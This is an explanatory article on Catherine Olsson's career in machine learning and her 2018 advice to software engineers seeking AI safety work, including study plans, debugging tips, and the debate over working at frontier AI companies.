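# Catherine Olsson's views on machine learning engineering as a route into AI safety

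## Her move from neuroscience to machine learning

Catherine Olsson is a machine learning engineer and researcher. In 2016 she left a doctorate in computational neuroscience to write software at OpenAI, and she has since worked at Google Brain, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and at the AI company Anthropic. She also gives career advice, and since 2018 she has told software engineers who want to work on AI safety that the route is often shorter than they think, with her own career as an example.

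Machine learning (ML) means building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote by hand. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems, especially powerful ones. Olsson does not regard it as a single field. In *PhD or programming?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she told Wiblin and Harris (2018) that "AI safety" is at most the name of a community. Some of its members prove theorems about decision-making, while others train systems on human feedback, and the two kinds of work have little in common.

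ML research labs hire for two main jobs. A research scientist chooses research questions and leads the work on them. A research engineer builds, runs and debugs the experiments, often to test a scientist's ideas. Olsson said such titles approximate what a person is good at when they arrive. In 2018 she placed herself on the engineering side because she was still learning to pick a research direction and lead it alone.

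Much early recruitment into AI safety happened through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. Daniel Ziegler, the OpenAI research engineer interviewed with Olsson on the podcast, came to the field through EA, but Olsson mostly did not.

### Leaving the doctorate

Olsson graduated from MIT in 2013 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and brain and cognitive science, and a master of engineering in computer science. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019) lists these degrees and the M.Phil. in neuroscience she received from New York University in 2016, after three years of a doctorate she did not finish. She had gone there because of a general interest in minds and machines, both of which process information.

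She was unhappy at NYU for a long time and could not work out why, because both her laboratory and her project were good. She eventually decided that she was allowed to leave because she was unhappy, even if she could not explain it. She said she would have left after two years, but NYU was less lenient than some universities about leaves of absence, and she spent her third year trying to make the doctorate work.

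Olsson came up with her explanations for leaving her doctorate afterwards, and she calls them hypotheses. The work was comparatively solitary, and results came slowly. She also wasn't trying to bring about any particular outcome in the world, so she kept wondering what the work would matter. She added that some people do well on scientific curiosity alone, but she needed other motives too. She gave these reasons after finding work she preferred, and they account only for her own decision. The first two explain why she looked towards software engineering, where people more often work in teams and find out quickly whether something runs.

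### OpenAI

Olsson expected her work to be less interesting after the change. She pictured herself doing data science at a company she did not care about, where livelier colleagues would make up for it. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder who had also been at MIT and whom she knew slightly, to ask whether the company had any jobs. It was hiring software engineers.

By her own account, her motives were mixed. Deep learning, the branch of ML that uses many-layered neural networks, was on the rise and offered prestige and high pay. Several of her friends also worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she wanted to understand why. Her own concern grew after she joined OpenAI and found how few people were thinking seriously about the long term. She was therefore working in ML before she turned towards safety, which is relevant to her advice for people who start with a concern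 about safety.

OpenAI responded by giving her a trial. In the spring of 2016, she spent afternoons and evenings building an API, an interface that lets other programs use a tool, for something OpenAI had already made. The tool was probably Gym, a kit OpenAI had released that April for comparing algorithms in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. In OpenAI's *Team update August*, Brockman and his colleague Jie Tang credited her with Gym's API and reported that it already had users in four other programming languages.

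After the trial went well, she moved to San Francisco without an offer, hoping that OpenAI would take her and considering other jobs in case it did not. She called this "a bit of a leap of faith". OpenAI first took her on "for a more limited period of time", alongside several doctoral students. By the time OpenAI published its *Team update*, when the company had 45 people, she was one of seven former interns who had joined full-time.

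She got in by stages, and either side could have stopped at any of them. She was an unusual candidate for a software job. According to the first notice, she had perfect grades at MIT, extensive research experience and six years of teaching programming and applied mathematics. Olsson credits much of this move to luck, since OpenAI happened to need people like her in the year she quit.

Her first large project there was Universe. In reinforcement learning, the program being trained (the "agent") needs an environment to act in, commonly a game. Researchers were working with a small number of these, and Universe was meant to speed up research by supplying far more. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) describes how each game or application ran on a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would, while a separate channel carried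 the reward. Flash games had no common way of reporting a score, so OpenAI built a neural network to read it off the screen. The December 2016 release included a thousand environments. OpenAI credited Olsson, Brockman and Alex Ray with the core infrastructure, and listed Olsson for four other parts of the project.

Researchers did not adopt Universe. Olsson explains that its environments ran in real time, while much of the progress in reinforcement learning came from running games faster than that. Their quality was also uneven, so researchers could not be sure what training signal the agent was getting, and people in the field preferred a few environments they knew intimately. OpenAI's launch text supports her on both speed and quality. Agents had to cope with fluctuating delays, which OpenAI presented as real-world "griminess", and only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward function.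 Olsson still thought that something like Universe would be a useful target for agents that carry skills from one task to another, but that it was the wrong next step for researchers at the time.

She then joined the team training agents to play Dota 2, a computer game between two sides of five players, as the project was starting. Her job was to evaluate the agents. They learned by self-play, practising against themselves, so the score stayed tied even if they improved enormously. The solution was to save copies of the agent at different stages, play past and future versions against one another, and track how the win rates changed.

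A rating system can turn such results into one number per player, as in chess, by inferring each player's strength from wins and losses. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) charts the company's best bot by its TrueSkill, a rating of this kind, computed from simulated games. In a month, the bot had gone from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals in one-on-one games. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot won a best-of-three match on stage against the professional player Dendi that August.

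### Google Brain

After OpenAI, Olsson joined Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI research groups, as a research software engineer on Ian Goodfellow's team. The team studied adversarial machine learning, in which something is trying to make a model fail. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input that a model gets wrong after a change so slight that a person would hardly notice it. Olsson saw these errors as evidence that image classifiers had not learned the concepts people hoped they had, and that powerful systems built in a similar way would have the same fault unless somebody fixed it first. She said that nobody was likely to defeat a real system by changing every pixel a little, and that the work was valuable as a toy problem on which researchers could refine their ideas.

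Her main paper from this period, *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018), applied the tournament idea from games to image generation. It studied generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network, the generator, makes fake images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers treated both networks as players. In one experiment, they saved 20 versions of each network from a single training run, matched them against one another, and rated them with Glicko2, a system that estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. Ratings rose during training, in step with an established measure of image quality. When the researchers left out all matches between versions from distant stages of training, the plain win rate stopped being informative, but the skill rating still tracked the improvement.

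The method was useful where the standard measures worked poorly. When a model was trained to draw apples in the style of hand-made sketches, a score based on an image classifier was highest for the untrained version, although the drawings were visibly getting better. The tournament rating improved as the drawings did. Olsson and her co-authors also noted that a rating is meaningful only within its own tournament, and that a generator can do well by repeating the same few good images. They cited OpenAI's 2017 work as an earlier use of skill ratings for game-playing systems. The method closely resembles Olsson's engineering work on Dota 2, which apparently supplied the idea for this research at her next employer.

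Her neuroscience helped less directly. At NYU she had fitted statistical models to data, and she could still explain the trade-offs between different kinds of Bayesian model fitting. Her job at Google did not require that knowledge, but the NYU work had given her what she called statistical maturity. She had written some code in Theano, an early library for building neural networks, but Google used its own library, TensorFlow. She knew too little TensorFlow to do what Google had hired her for, and she learned it after she arrived. She already had a computer science degree, three years of quantitative research and her time at OpenAI behind her, so she only had to learn the library. Her story is good evidence that an employer will wait for a strong candidate to learn a new library, but much weaker evidence that someone can learn statistics or programming from scratch on the job.

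### Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

In January 2019 Olsson stopped building systems for a while and joined Open Philanthropy as a senior program associate for potential risks from advanced AI. She was still there in July 2020, making grants for technical research, when Collins (2020) profiled her for her old school's magazine in *Catherine Olsson ’08*. She worried there that companies might one day use virtual staff for knowledge work and put them in charge of important business or policy processes, and she questioned whether people could still halt the disruption if such a system committed to a serious mistake.

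By March 2022 she had returned to technical work, at Anthropic. The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022) introduced her that August as a member of technical staff who focused on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. She was still at the company when outsiders began to discuss whether it would go public.

In 2018, Olsson told Wiblin and Harris, "I don't think my technical output has yet been that impactful". She thought she had helped mainly by taking part in conversations, and she regarded the rest of her work as preparation. The paper that makes this remark look dated appeared in March 2022, when she was at her fourth employer since NYU. Anyone who takes her career as a model should distinguish the months it took her to get into the field from the almost six years between her message to Brockman and that paper.

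*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. An induction head is a small mechanism in a transformer that searches for an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, it makes "sat" more likely. The researchers found that these heads form early in training, at the same point where the model suddenly gets much better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of that ability in models of every size.

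The evidence for the proposal is stronger for small models than for large ones. In small models, the researchers disabled the heads and in-context learning dropped sharply, which is causal evidence. For large models they had mainly correlations, as they acknowledged. Olsson is listed first among the paper's 26 authors and is one of three core research contributors. The researchers compare their indirect method to one used in neuroscience, her earlier field, where a scientist learns what a part of the brain does by following its development or studying patients with an injury to it.

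Later research has filled some of the gaps. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that disabled every induction head in three language models as they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) then did no better than chance. One with 3 billion stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Disabling the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made little difference. This is causal evidence from moderate-sized models on one synthetic task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

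## What she tells engineers to do

Olsson based her advice on the state of research in 2018. She told Wiblin and Harris that some safety problems were ready for engineers to work on and others were not. To explain the difference, she used the idea of a paradigm, from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. A field has a paradigm when its researchers share questions and tools and agree on what counts as progress. She thought research on adversarial examples had reached that point, so a competent engineer who knew TensorFlow and could read papers could work on new attacks and defences without first having to define the field. Other safety questions had no paradigm, and she doubted that anyone knew a reliable way to create one.

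Some of the available work did not require ML. Ziegler's team at OpenAI, then about six people, had just opened a job for a general software engineer. The tasks included building a website to collect training data from people, making the team's ML code run faster, and managing its experiments.

If teams already have work like this to do, an engineer gains little from years of general preparation. It is better to find out what one team needs, learn that, and apply.

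Olsson preferred to think about skills instead of job titles, and she sorted the skills into roughly four kinds:

- ordinary software engineering, such as building environments for reinforcement learning or a dashboard where researchers can follow their experiments
- ML implementation, which means turning an idea for an algorithm into code and working out why the code does not give the expected results
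- research direction, or choosing which problems and approaches to try next
- ML theory, such as proving a limit on how well a system can learn from a certain kind of data

Every job title covers a blend of these, so a research engineer also chooses some research directions. Projects differ a lot in how much theory they need. Making reinforcement learning run faster on more machines probably takes none, while proving an impossibility theorem about adversarial examples takes a great deal. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of an ML researcher's work was the same as an engineer's.

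Olsson also thought everyone who entered the field had lopsided skills, so a single gap rarely ruled anyone out. Until then, few people had studied ML as undergraduates, and most had pieced their knowledge together from related subjects. She noticed this was starting to change, so her point is weaker for anyone applying today.

### The November 2018 guide

Olsson set out the steps in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a written guide from 80,000 Hours that accompanies the podcast. Wiblin and Harris credit the guide to her, but the text uses "we" and 80,000 Hours has edited it since, so the safest points to attribute to her are those she also made on the podcast.

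The guide distinguishes between software engineering jobs that don't require ML experience and ML or research engineering jobs that require it. The starting criteria are the same for both: a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety, usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and enough skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. Someone who meets them may be able to apply for the first kind of job straight away, but may need a few months of study for the second, in addition to the years already spent becoming a strong software engineer.

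She tells readers to find out whether they like the daily work before committing those months. The first suggested reading is Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. Rahtz had heard that reproducing papers was a good way to improve at ML, and chose one about training an agent on human feedback. He enjoyed the project a great deal, but it was not what he had expected.

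The next step is to learn the basics, which an employed engineer can do in a few hours a week with an online course. Olsson recommended fast.ai, which puts practical work before mathematics. She thought people who started by reimplementing a paper often got stuck because they could not tell what to do first or whether they were making progress, and that a course could give them smaller steps. She also suggested asking a manager for time to learn ML and apply it to the company's products. A laptop is enough for simple problems, but larger ones need a graphics processor, which an engineer can buy or rent.

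The main stage is learning to implement and debug ML algorithms, which takes at least 200 hours of focused work, according to the guide. The reader picks a subfield that matters to a particular lab, reads a few dozen of the subfield's key papers, and reimplements a few of the algorithms they rely on. The guide suggests deep reinforcement learning, defences against adversarial examples, interpretability, or verification, which aims to prove that a neural network will behave within set limits. The reader does not have to keep up with the newest papers, invent anything, or concentrate on safety. Well-known algorithms are probably better to learn from.

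Olsson wanted people to contact the team they hoped to join during this stage, before they had spent most of the hours. A manager who sees the plan can suggest better materials and point out skills the job does not need. After that, they check which research areas the company works on and apply, naming the ones that interest them. Asking to work on "value alignment" at a company where nobody studies it shows that an applicant has not researched the company.

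The tools and vacancies in the guide are out of date. It assumed readers would use TensorFlow, and it listed openings at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and several smaller organisations, at least one of which had closed by the time of a later edit. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in an unsigned update that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. There is no sign that Olsson wrote the update.

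### Why she wants a narrow plan

Olsson recommends aiming at one job mainly because it lets people check their progress. She advised them to replace "learn X" with "learn to do X". People who set out to learn reinforcement learning have no way of knowing when they have finished, but if they set out to implement DQN, an algorithm that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, they can run the program and see whether it plays.

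She also complained that reading lists of a dozen books intimidated people new to AI safety, who concluded that they had to master several fields before they could start. The most common failure she saw was people who wanted to "get good at ML" and "work on AI safety" reading a lot without direction and ending up prepared for no particular job. She had nothing against reading widely for context, as long as people didn't mistake it for interview preparation.

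The guide does recommend a few dozen papers, but they all come from one subfield, chosen with a laboratory in mind, and the reader implements several of them in code.

She told people to write down exactly what they planned to study and show it to someone who already had the job, so they could find out what to leave out. An outsider can't easily judge which parts are essential, and the person reading the plan might reply that half or even two thirds of it is unnecessary. She based this advice on conversations with people and gave no figures for how often such plans worked. Still, asking takes only one email, and the reply comes before the months of study.

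For the same reason, Olsson had never implemented proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler spent longer on than on most others. Her work on environments had taught her how fast different algorithms ran, but none of her projects had required her to write PPO. She said she was "doing just fine" and knew how she would learn it if she had to.

### Ziegler's six weeks

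The guide's worked example is Ziegler. He had started a doctorate in ML at Stanford with almost no background in the field, and went on leave after two weeks. In January 2018 he had strong software skills but only basic knowledge of ML. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare for a job there. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning that Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team, had put together.

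Ziegler and a housemate worked through 20 to 30 of the papers. They spent about an hour and a half reading each one separately and half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours each in total. They spent most of the remaining time on code. They implemented DQN and some of its extensions, which learn to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. They also implemented PPO and two other policy gradient methods, which directly adjust how the agent chooses actions, making actions that lead to more reward more likely.

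Each algorithm took 2 to 10 days, with some overlap while experiments ran. They tested each one first in a very easy environment, then in harder ones, up to Atari games such as Breakout. They learned that an environment easy for one algorithm can be hard for another. For example, Cartpole is a simple balancing task, but it has a long time horizon, which some algorithms handle badly.

Once an algorithm partly worked, they looked for remaining bugs before adjusting its settings. They reread the code and tracked measurements such as entropy (how random the agent's choices are). They stopped working on some algorithms once they had a version that more or less worked, but they continued with PPO until they came close to the results of Baselines, OpenAI's public set of reference implementations.

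At 40 hours a week, the six weeks Ziegler and his housemate spent would come to 240 hours each, which is above the guide's 200-hour minimum before subtracting reading time. They worked 12 hours a day in some of those weeks, and if they did so five days a week for half the period, the total would be 300 hours each. An employed engineer with 10 free hours a week would need 20 weeks to reach the minimum. Olsson was therefore optimistic when she said on the podcast that someone could do this as a side project by giving up their other hobbies for a month, because 200 hours in a month amounts to a second full-time job.

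Ziegler got the job and started in May. By the end of the six weeks he could discuss the main ideas in reinforcement learning and turn the mathematics in a paper into working code. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and mathematics behind ML, and he admitted that his knowledge was shaky and that he had got through his interviews without a firm grasp of some of the basics. He expected most people to need longer. His case shows that preparing for one team's interview can work very fast for a strong programmer with a study partner and advice from the head of that team, though a single case isn't enough to tell how often it works.

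Olsson thought that understanding a few mathematical ideas well was worth more than being able to do many calculations. Her example was the gradient, a measure of how the model's error would change if its adjustable numbers changed slightly. Training uses gradients to decide how to change those numbers. TensorFlow calculates them automatically, so an engineer seldom has to. But an engineer who doesn't know what a gradient is won't think to inspect one when part of a model stops learning.

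### Debugging and reimplementation

Olsson thought software engineers would find debugging ML the least familiar skill. In ordinary software, an engineer can follow the program step by step to the line where something goes wrong. In ML, if a number comes out too big, there may be no single line where it went wrong, so the engineer has to test guesses about the system as a whole.

She relied on sanity tests, simple checks that a working system should pass easily. One was whether the model could memorise its training set. A useful model has to do well on new data, which is harder, so a model that cannot memorise its training examples has a basic fault. It may be too small, or some part of it may not be learning. Adjusting the finer settings before fixing that fault would waste time.

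Ziegler and his housemate found one bug with a test of this sort. Their PPO agent was supposed to receive a bonus for keeping its choices varied, but the choices kept becoming less varied. Eventually they turned the bonus up as far as it would go, and this had no effect, so they knew the bonus was not reaching the agent. The cause was a TensorFlow function that failed to pass gradients back through one of its inputs. The bug took them a week. Olsson recognised the experience at once, and told listeners that mysterious bugs did not mean they were bad at the work.

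Because tests catch so little, she valued research code that a colleague could read and check quickly over code with exhaustive tests. She also valued trying things out quickly, and mentioned a successful research engineer who had learned to do this by building web startups.

Papers often omit details that matter. Olsson had more luck reading open-source implementations line by line and asking why the programmer had made each choice. Ziegler had a similar experience with PPO, where the exact way Baselines processed the Atari screen images affected his results more than fixing real bugs did. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who tried to reproduce DQN, write in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that original publications can't always include every important setting and engineering solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* adds that randomness in the environments and methods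 makes published results hard to interpret. A beginner who falls short of a published score may therefore have made no mistake, so the score is a poor test of ability.

Olsson and Ziegler differed slightly on how soon people can tell whether they are suited to the work. Ziegler thought that a couple of days of trying to replicate a paper would show whether someone found it unbearable. Olsson remembered an OpenAI engineer who needed a month to debug one algorithm, and thought that a weekend here and there would not be a good test. Both can be right, since Ziegler was talking about whether someone can stand the frustration, and Olsson about whether they can get the algorithm to work.

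Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave similar advice in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019). Carey told engineers to spend a month trying to replicate one paper, and said that a beginner normally needs one to six weeks of full-time work to do it. Six full-time weeks on a single paper is more than the guide's 200 hours, which is best read as a minimum. Carey also said that six months of replicating papers was much more often the right choice than six months of mathematics.

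Carey differed from Olsson in suggesting a paper from a safety workshop, whereas the guide's readers were free to ignore safety while they learned. He also said that someone who could not get an internship, a reasonably good ML job or a place on a strong master's course might have to accept that ML research engineering would not work out. Olsson was more inclined to tell people who struggled that their opportunity might not have come yet. Ziegler agreed with Carey's advice, and suggested also reimplementing a few papers roughly, without trying to match their results. He had done this himself, so his agreement adds little independent evidence.

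### When to apply

Olsson thought many people waited too long to apply. On the podcast she told engineers who had not yet tried for the job they wanted to "just try", because they might already be ready.

She repeated the advice on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *How to tell when it's time to leave the private sector*, someone starting a software job at a big firm asked whether to leave for a non-profit now, in two years or in five. They wanted to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) but worried about competing with everyone else who had the same idea. Olsson suggested looking at the job postings, asking "Do you even plausibly fit", and applying if the answer was yes and the job appealed. Her reply appears in *All of catherio's Comments + Replies*, where another comment, "Catherine here, I work for Open Phil", identifies the account as hers.

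Her reply links to *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (2019), a blog post about why programming jobs at EA organisations stayed open for a long time even though many programmers in the movement wanted more valuable work. In an email survey of 40 people, mostly engineers, 30% were interested in switching and 40% were potentially interested. The survey was small, but it helps to explain her answer. If suitable people are holding back because they assume that others are better, they can correct that mistake with less effort by applying than by preparing for another year.

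She warned engineers who got an interview to be open about what they did not know, because the interviewer would ask about anything they claimed to know.

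## Where to learn: safety teams, other laboratories or a doctorate

Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that people deciding where to learn would miss important problems and good mentors if they looked only at teams that call themselves safety teams. This follows from her view that AI safety is a community rather than a single field. When Ziegler said he had joined OpenAI's safety team because it had the best approach, she asked, "Approach to what?" He answered that AI systems might soon outperform people at many kinds of thinking, and that there would be strong incentives to deploy them before anyone knew how to specify what they should do. Someone who can describe the problem this specifically can look for everyone working on it, whatever they call their work.

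Olsson's example was Google Brain, where hardly anyone described their work as AI safety. She preferred to define the goal as widening the range of outcomes people can get from AI. If developers can only build systems that push one number as high as possible, and cannot inspect or correct them, most of the available outcomes are bad. A lot of work at Google counted under this definition, including interpretability, protecting users' data, and fairness. She even included teams studying how to build people's preferences into computer-generated music and art. Almost anything that makes AI easier to steer fits her definition, including work that mainly makes AI a better product.

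She went further and said that working only on safety problems was harmful, because more established fields supply techniques and inspiration. She expected that someone who did a doctorate in unrelated theoretical computer science and then moved to safety would do well. Ziegler pointed out that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher then at OpenAI, had done that. Ziegler explained the benefit by saying that safety has no well-developed paradigm, so it is hard to learn how to do research and how to work on safety at the same time.

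The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours now gives similar advice. Its *AI safety technical research* says that much relevant academic research, such as work on adversarial examples, is not labelled as safety, and that internships specifically in safety can offer less mentoring and make it harder to publish. 80,000 Hours also published Olsson's guide, so its agreement is only partly independent.

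Olsson went further in an online comment eight days after the podcast came out. She wrote that someone who could get a job anywhere in Google Brain, DeepMind or another industry laboratory could probably "hill-climb" to "relevant mentorship", or reach it by a series of small moves. As further evidence, she said she knew of researchers who worked on relevant topics and cared about the long term but were not on a safety team.

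Her observation shows that suitable mentors existed outside safety teams, but not that they had time for new colleagues or that managers let people change subject. The 80,000 Hours guide also warned that research engineering jobs outside safety were likely to be more competitive than those on safety teams.

### Work that only resembles safety work

Olsson also warned that it was easy to make the opposite mistake and do something that "just rhymes with the problems that you care about" but does nothing to solve them. She said such work could still be a reasonable way to get experience. Ziegler had also used the word "rhyme" to describe the research he expected to do at Stanford.

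Wiblin asked about people who join an AI company to do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and hope to have a good influence by being there. Ziegler thought it helped to have more people who cared about safety, though he considered direct work significantly more valuable. Olsson was stricter, saying that belonging to an organisation and caring in the abstract was "not an impact plan". She said a person might take an unrelated project because it came with a better mentor. They might also aim for a senior position, but in that case she thought they should study what leads organisations to make safe or unsafe decisions, because knowing that a problem exists is not a skill.

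She also distinguished between what a company researches and what it releases. An ordinary software engineer on Google's cloud service doesn't choose research questions, but can contribute to the procedures for deciding what to build and deploy.

Olsson twice gave a lightning talk on why anyone should care about adversarial examples, and in 2019 she turned it into an essay for general readers. *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, her post introducing the essay to AI safety researchers, distinguishes unsolved problems from threat models, which describe what an actual attacker might want and be able to do. ML experts usually know the difference, she wrote, but journalists and policy people often miss it. She took the idea from Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents. Demski had contrasted an "intellectual puzzle", which people study because something about it confuses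 them, with an "instrumental strategy", which they pursue as a step towards a particular goal.

In the standard version of the puzzle, the attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. This limit makes the problem precise enough for researchers to compare defences, but real attackers can ignore it. On the podcast, Olsson said the small-changes version was still productive but was becoming dated, and she wanted the field to adopt a more realistic model of an attacker. In 2025 the puzzle was still largely unsolved, and much of the field had moved on to attacks on language models. A newcomer can learn a great deal from a problem like this, as long as they don't mistake the work for protecting real systems against imminent attacks.

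### Could the job do harm?

In her answer to Wiblin, Olsson discussed whether a job at an AI company would do any good, but not whether it could do harm. The leading companies are trying to build systems that could transform society, and nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Anyone who helps the companies go faster leaves less time to learn how to make those systems safe.

80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review substantially revised in August 2024. The argument applies to sales, recruitment and communications as well as engineering, since nearly every job at a company helps it to succeed. The review advises readers to avoid most of these jobs unless they strongly trust the company's leaders. When 80,000 Hours reposted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said that events since the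 first version had made it more concerned.

Safety research can also speed up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The team Ziegler joined was developing methods of this kind. These methods made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably accelerated the whole field.

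Joe Rogero takes the objection furthest in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025), also published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Several promising software engineers had asked Rogero whether they should work at such a lab, and Rogero always said no. Rogero argues that the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, that none of them is on track to keep such machines under control, and that most of their safety work either enables further scaling or provides an excuse for it. In Rogero's view, even an engineer who refuses capabilities tasks contributes to the problem, because the employer can use the safety results to improve its next model. Interpretability, the field Olsson later joined at Anthropic, is one of Rogero's examples, because a researcher who understands how a network works may also see how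 to make it more efficient.

Rogero also disagrees with Olsson about where to learn, taking a view close to the reverse of what she wrote in 2018. Rogero used to think a leading laboratory was the best place to become an expert in ML, until a colleague pointed out how high the hiring bar was. In Rogero's view, anyone who clears it can probably do good research elsewhere already, and will find high turnover, chaotic teams and little direct mentoring inside. The date may explain part of the difference. Olsson described Google Brain as a place for basic research with less focus on general-purpose AI than OpenAI or DeepMind, whereas Rogero is writing about companies that compete to build it. Neither reports how a group of new recruits fared.

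An academic raised another drawback in the comments on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the announcement of a video channel. The academic wrote that career advice had for years given ethically motivated people permission to choose companies over badly paid university posts. In the academic's view, this led funders to lose interest in academic safety research and left fewer independent experts to criticise the companies or advise governments. The academic thought that only skilful people with some experience could do good from inside a company, which would rule out most beginners.

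The usual reply is that jobs differ. 80,000 Hours still recommends considering roles in safety research, information security and model release policy. People in these roles can work with stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can. The organisation guesses that much alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend) reduces risk overall, even when it also speeds up the field. It expects larger training runs to speed up the field the most, and adapting a finished model to speed it up less.

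80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway. A company that offers someone a job presumably expects them to do it better than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. One of its anonymous advisers argued that, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major ML conference, in 2021, one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field's capabilities work and could later contribute much more than that to safety. 80,000 Hours thinks this argument has some merit, but that people could use the same reasoning to justify unethical behaviour.

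The review discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. The funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Olsson worked.

Others defend these jobs for what they teach. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* was written by someone about to join a safety team at a leading company, who expected to learn how such companies develop and release AI in practice and to make better decisions later as a result. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* points to dozens of current and former employees who have used their position to influence AI. Three of its examples come from OpenAI. Current staff objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote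 *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario. However, Leung and Kokotajlo did this work after leaving OpenAI, and a list of successes doesn't show how many people tried and failed.

Readers of Rogero's essay tried to quantify the dispute. One wrote that if the companies had even a 20% chance of making superhuman AI safe, a person who raised it to 20.01% would have done something incredible. Another supposed that non-profit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem themselves. This reader thought the benefit would be gone if the new employee also sped up AI and so cut the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 percentage points.

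That figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and one success is enough. The employee's 0.01 points matter only in the 20% of cases where the non-profits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. The non-profits' lost 0.0025 points matter only in the 80% of cases where the companies fail, so they subtract the same 0.002 points. The answer depends on two very small effects that nobody has measured. Both readers made up their starting figures, and the second thought the companies' real chance was well below 20%.

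Someone defending a particular job would have to show that it reduces risk more than it speeds up AI, and that the same person could not do nearly as well elsewhere. Rogero would have to show that an extra safety researcher noticeably speeds up the companies, and that the companies would adopt safety methods developed outside. In an answer to a reader, Rogero addresses the second point and thinks capabilities staff could probably follow a complete manual if outsiders wrote one, though no such manual exists.

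Someone who takes the objection seriously can still follow most of Olsson's advice, but not her suggestion that a job anywhere in an industry laboratory is good enough. 80,000 Hours lists non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. It also lists government institutes, university groups, and companies that build products with ML without advancing the most powerful systems.

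### When a doctorate makes sense

Olsson started her doctorate at NYU without a clear goal and later left, but she did not turn against doctorates. She told Wiblin and Harris that a PhD was a little like a hackerspace, a shared workshop full of tools. Someone who arrives with a project, even one they will later throw away, can use the tools, but someone who just starts plugging things together will produce nothing.

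She recommended a doctorate to people who most needed long-term mentoring from someone with excellent research judgement, or who had a project of several years and could not get the time or money for it elsewhere. For those who needed only a year of mentoring, she suggested a residency, a paid training programme inside a research laboratory. The 2018 guide listed residencies at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft. For people who wanted to see the field as quickly as possible, she suggested an engineering job. Even an engineer who maintained TensorFlow, and did not work on any particular algorithm, would learn enough about deep learning to judge which problems deserved a few years of research.

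People could also take these routes one after another. She thought a year of building environments at OpenAI would have been a fantastic start to a doctorate, if she had then found a good mentor at a university. She advised against starting a doctorate straight after an undergraduate degree, because doctoral students, unlike undergraduates, mostly don't get their tasks from somebody else. She suggested that people first use a side project, or a job with some free time, to find out how they worked without instructions. In her view, applicants should either choose a department with two or three suitable advisers, or go to work with one particular professor and leave if that didn't work out.

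The best argument for a doctorate is that it gives people practice in setting and carrying out their own research agenda. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of people who lead safety research have a doctorate, and some jobs require one. That is partly because employers and universities select for doctorates, so their share among research leads overstates what the training contributes. Engineers can also become research leads, and some large laboratories distinguish less and less between the two roles.

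A doctorate takes four to six years of often isolated work and depends heavily on a supervisor who is hard to judge beforehand. Admission is also difficult, and for a top-20 ML programme 80,000 Hours suggests having a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

It nevertheless tells readers not to worry much about running out of time. Students can do useful safety research during the degree, people in any career spend the first couple of years learning, and students can drop out if they decide that AI is arriving sooner than expected. How well someone suits the work probably matters more than the delay.

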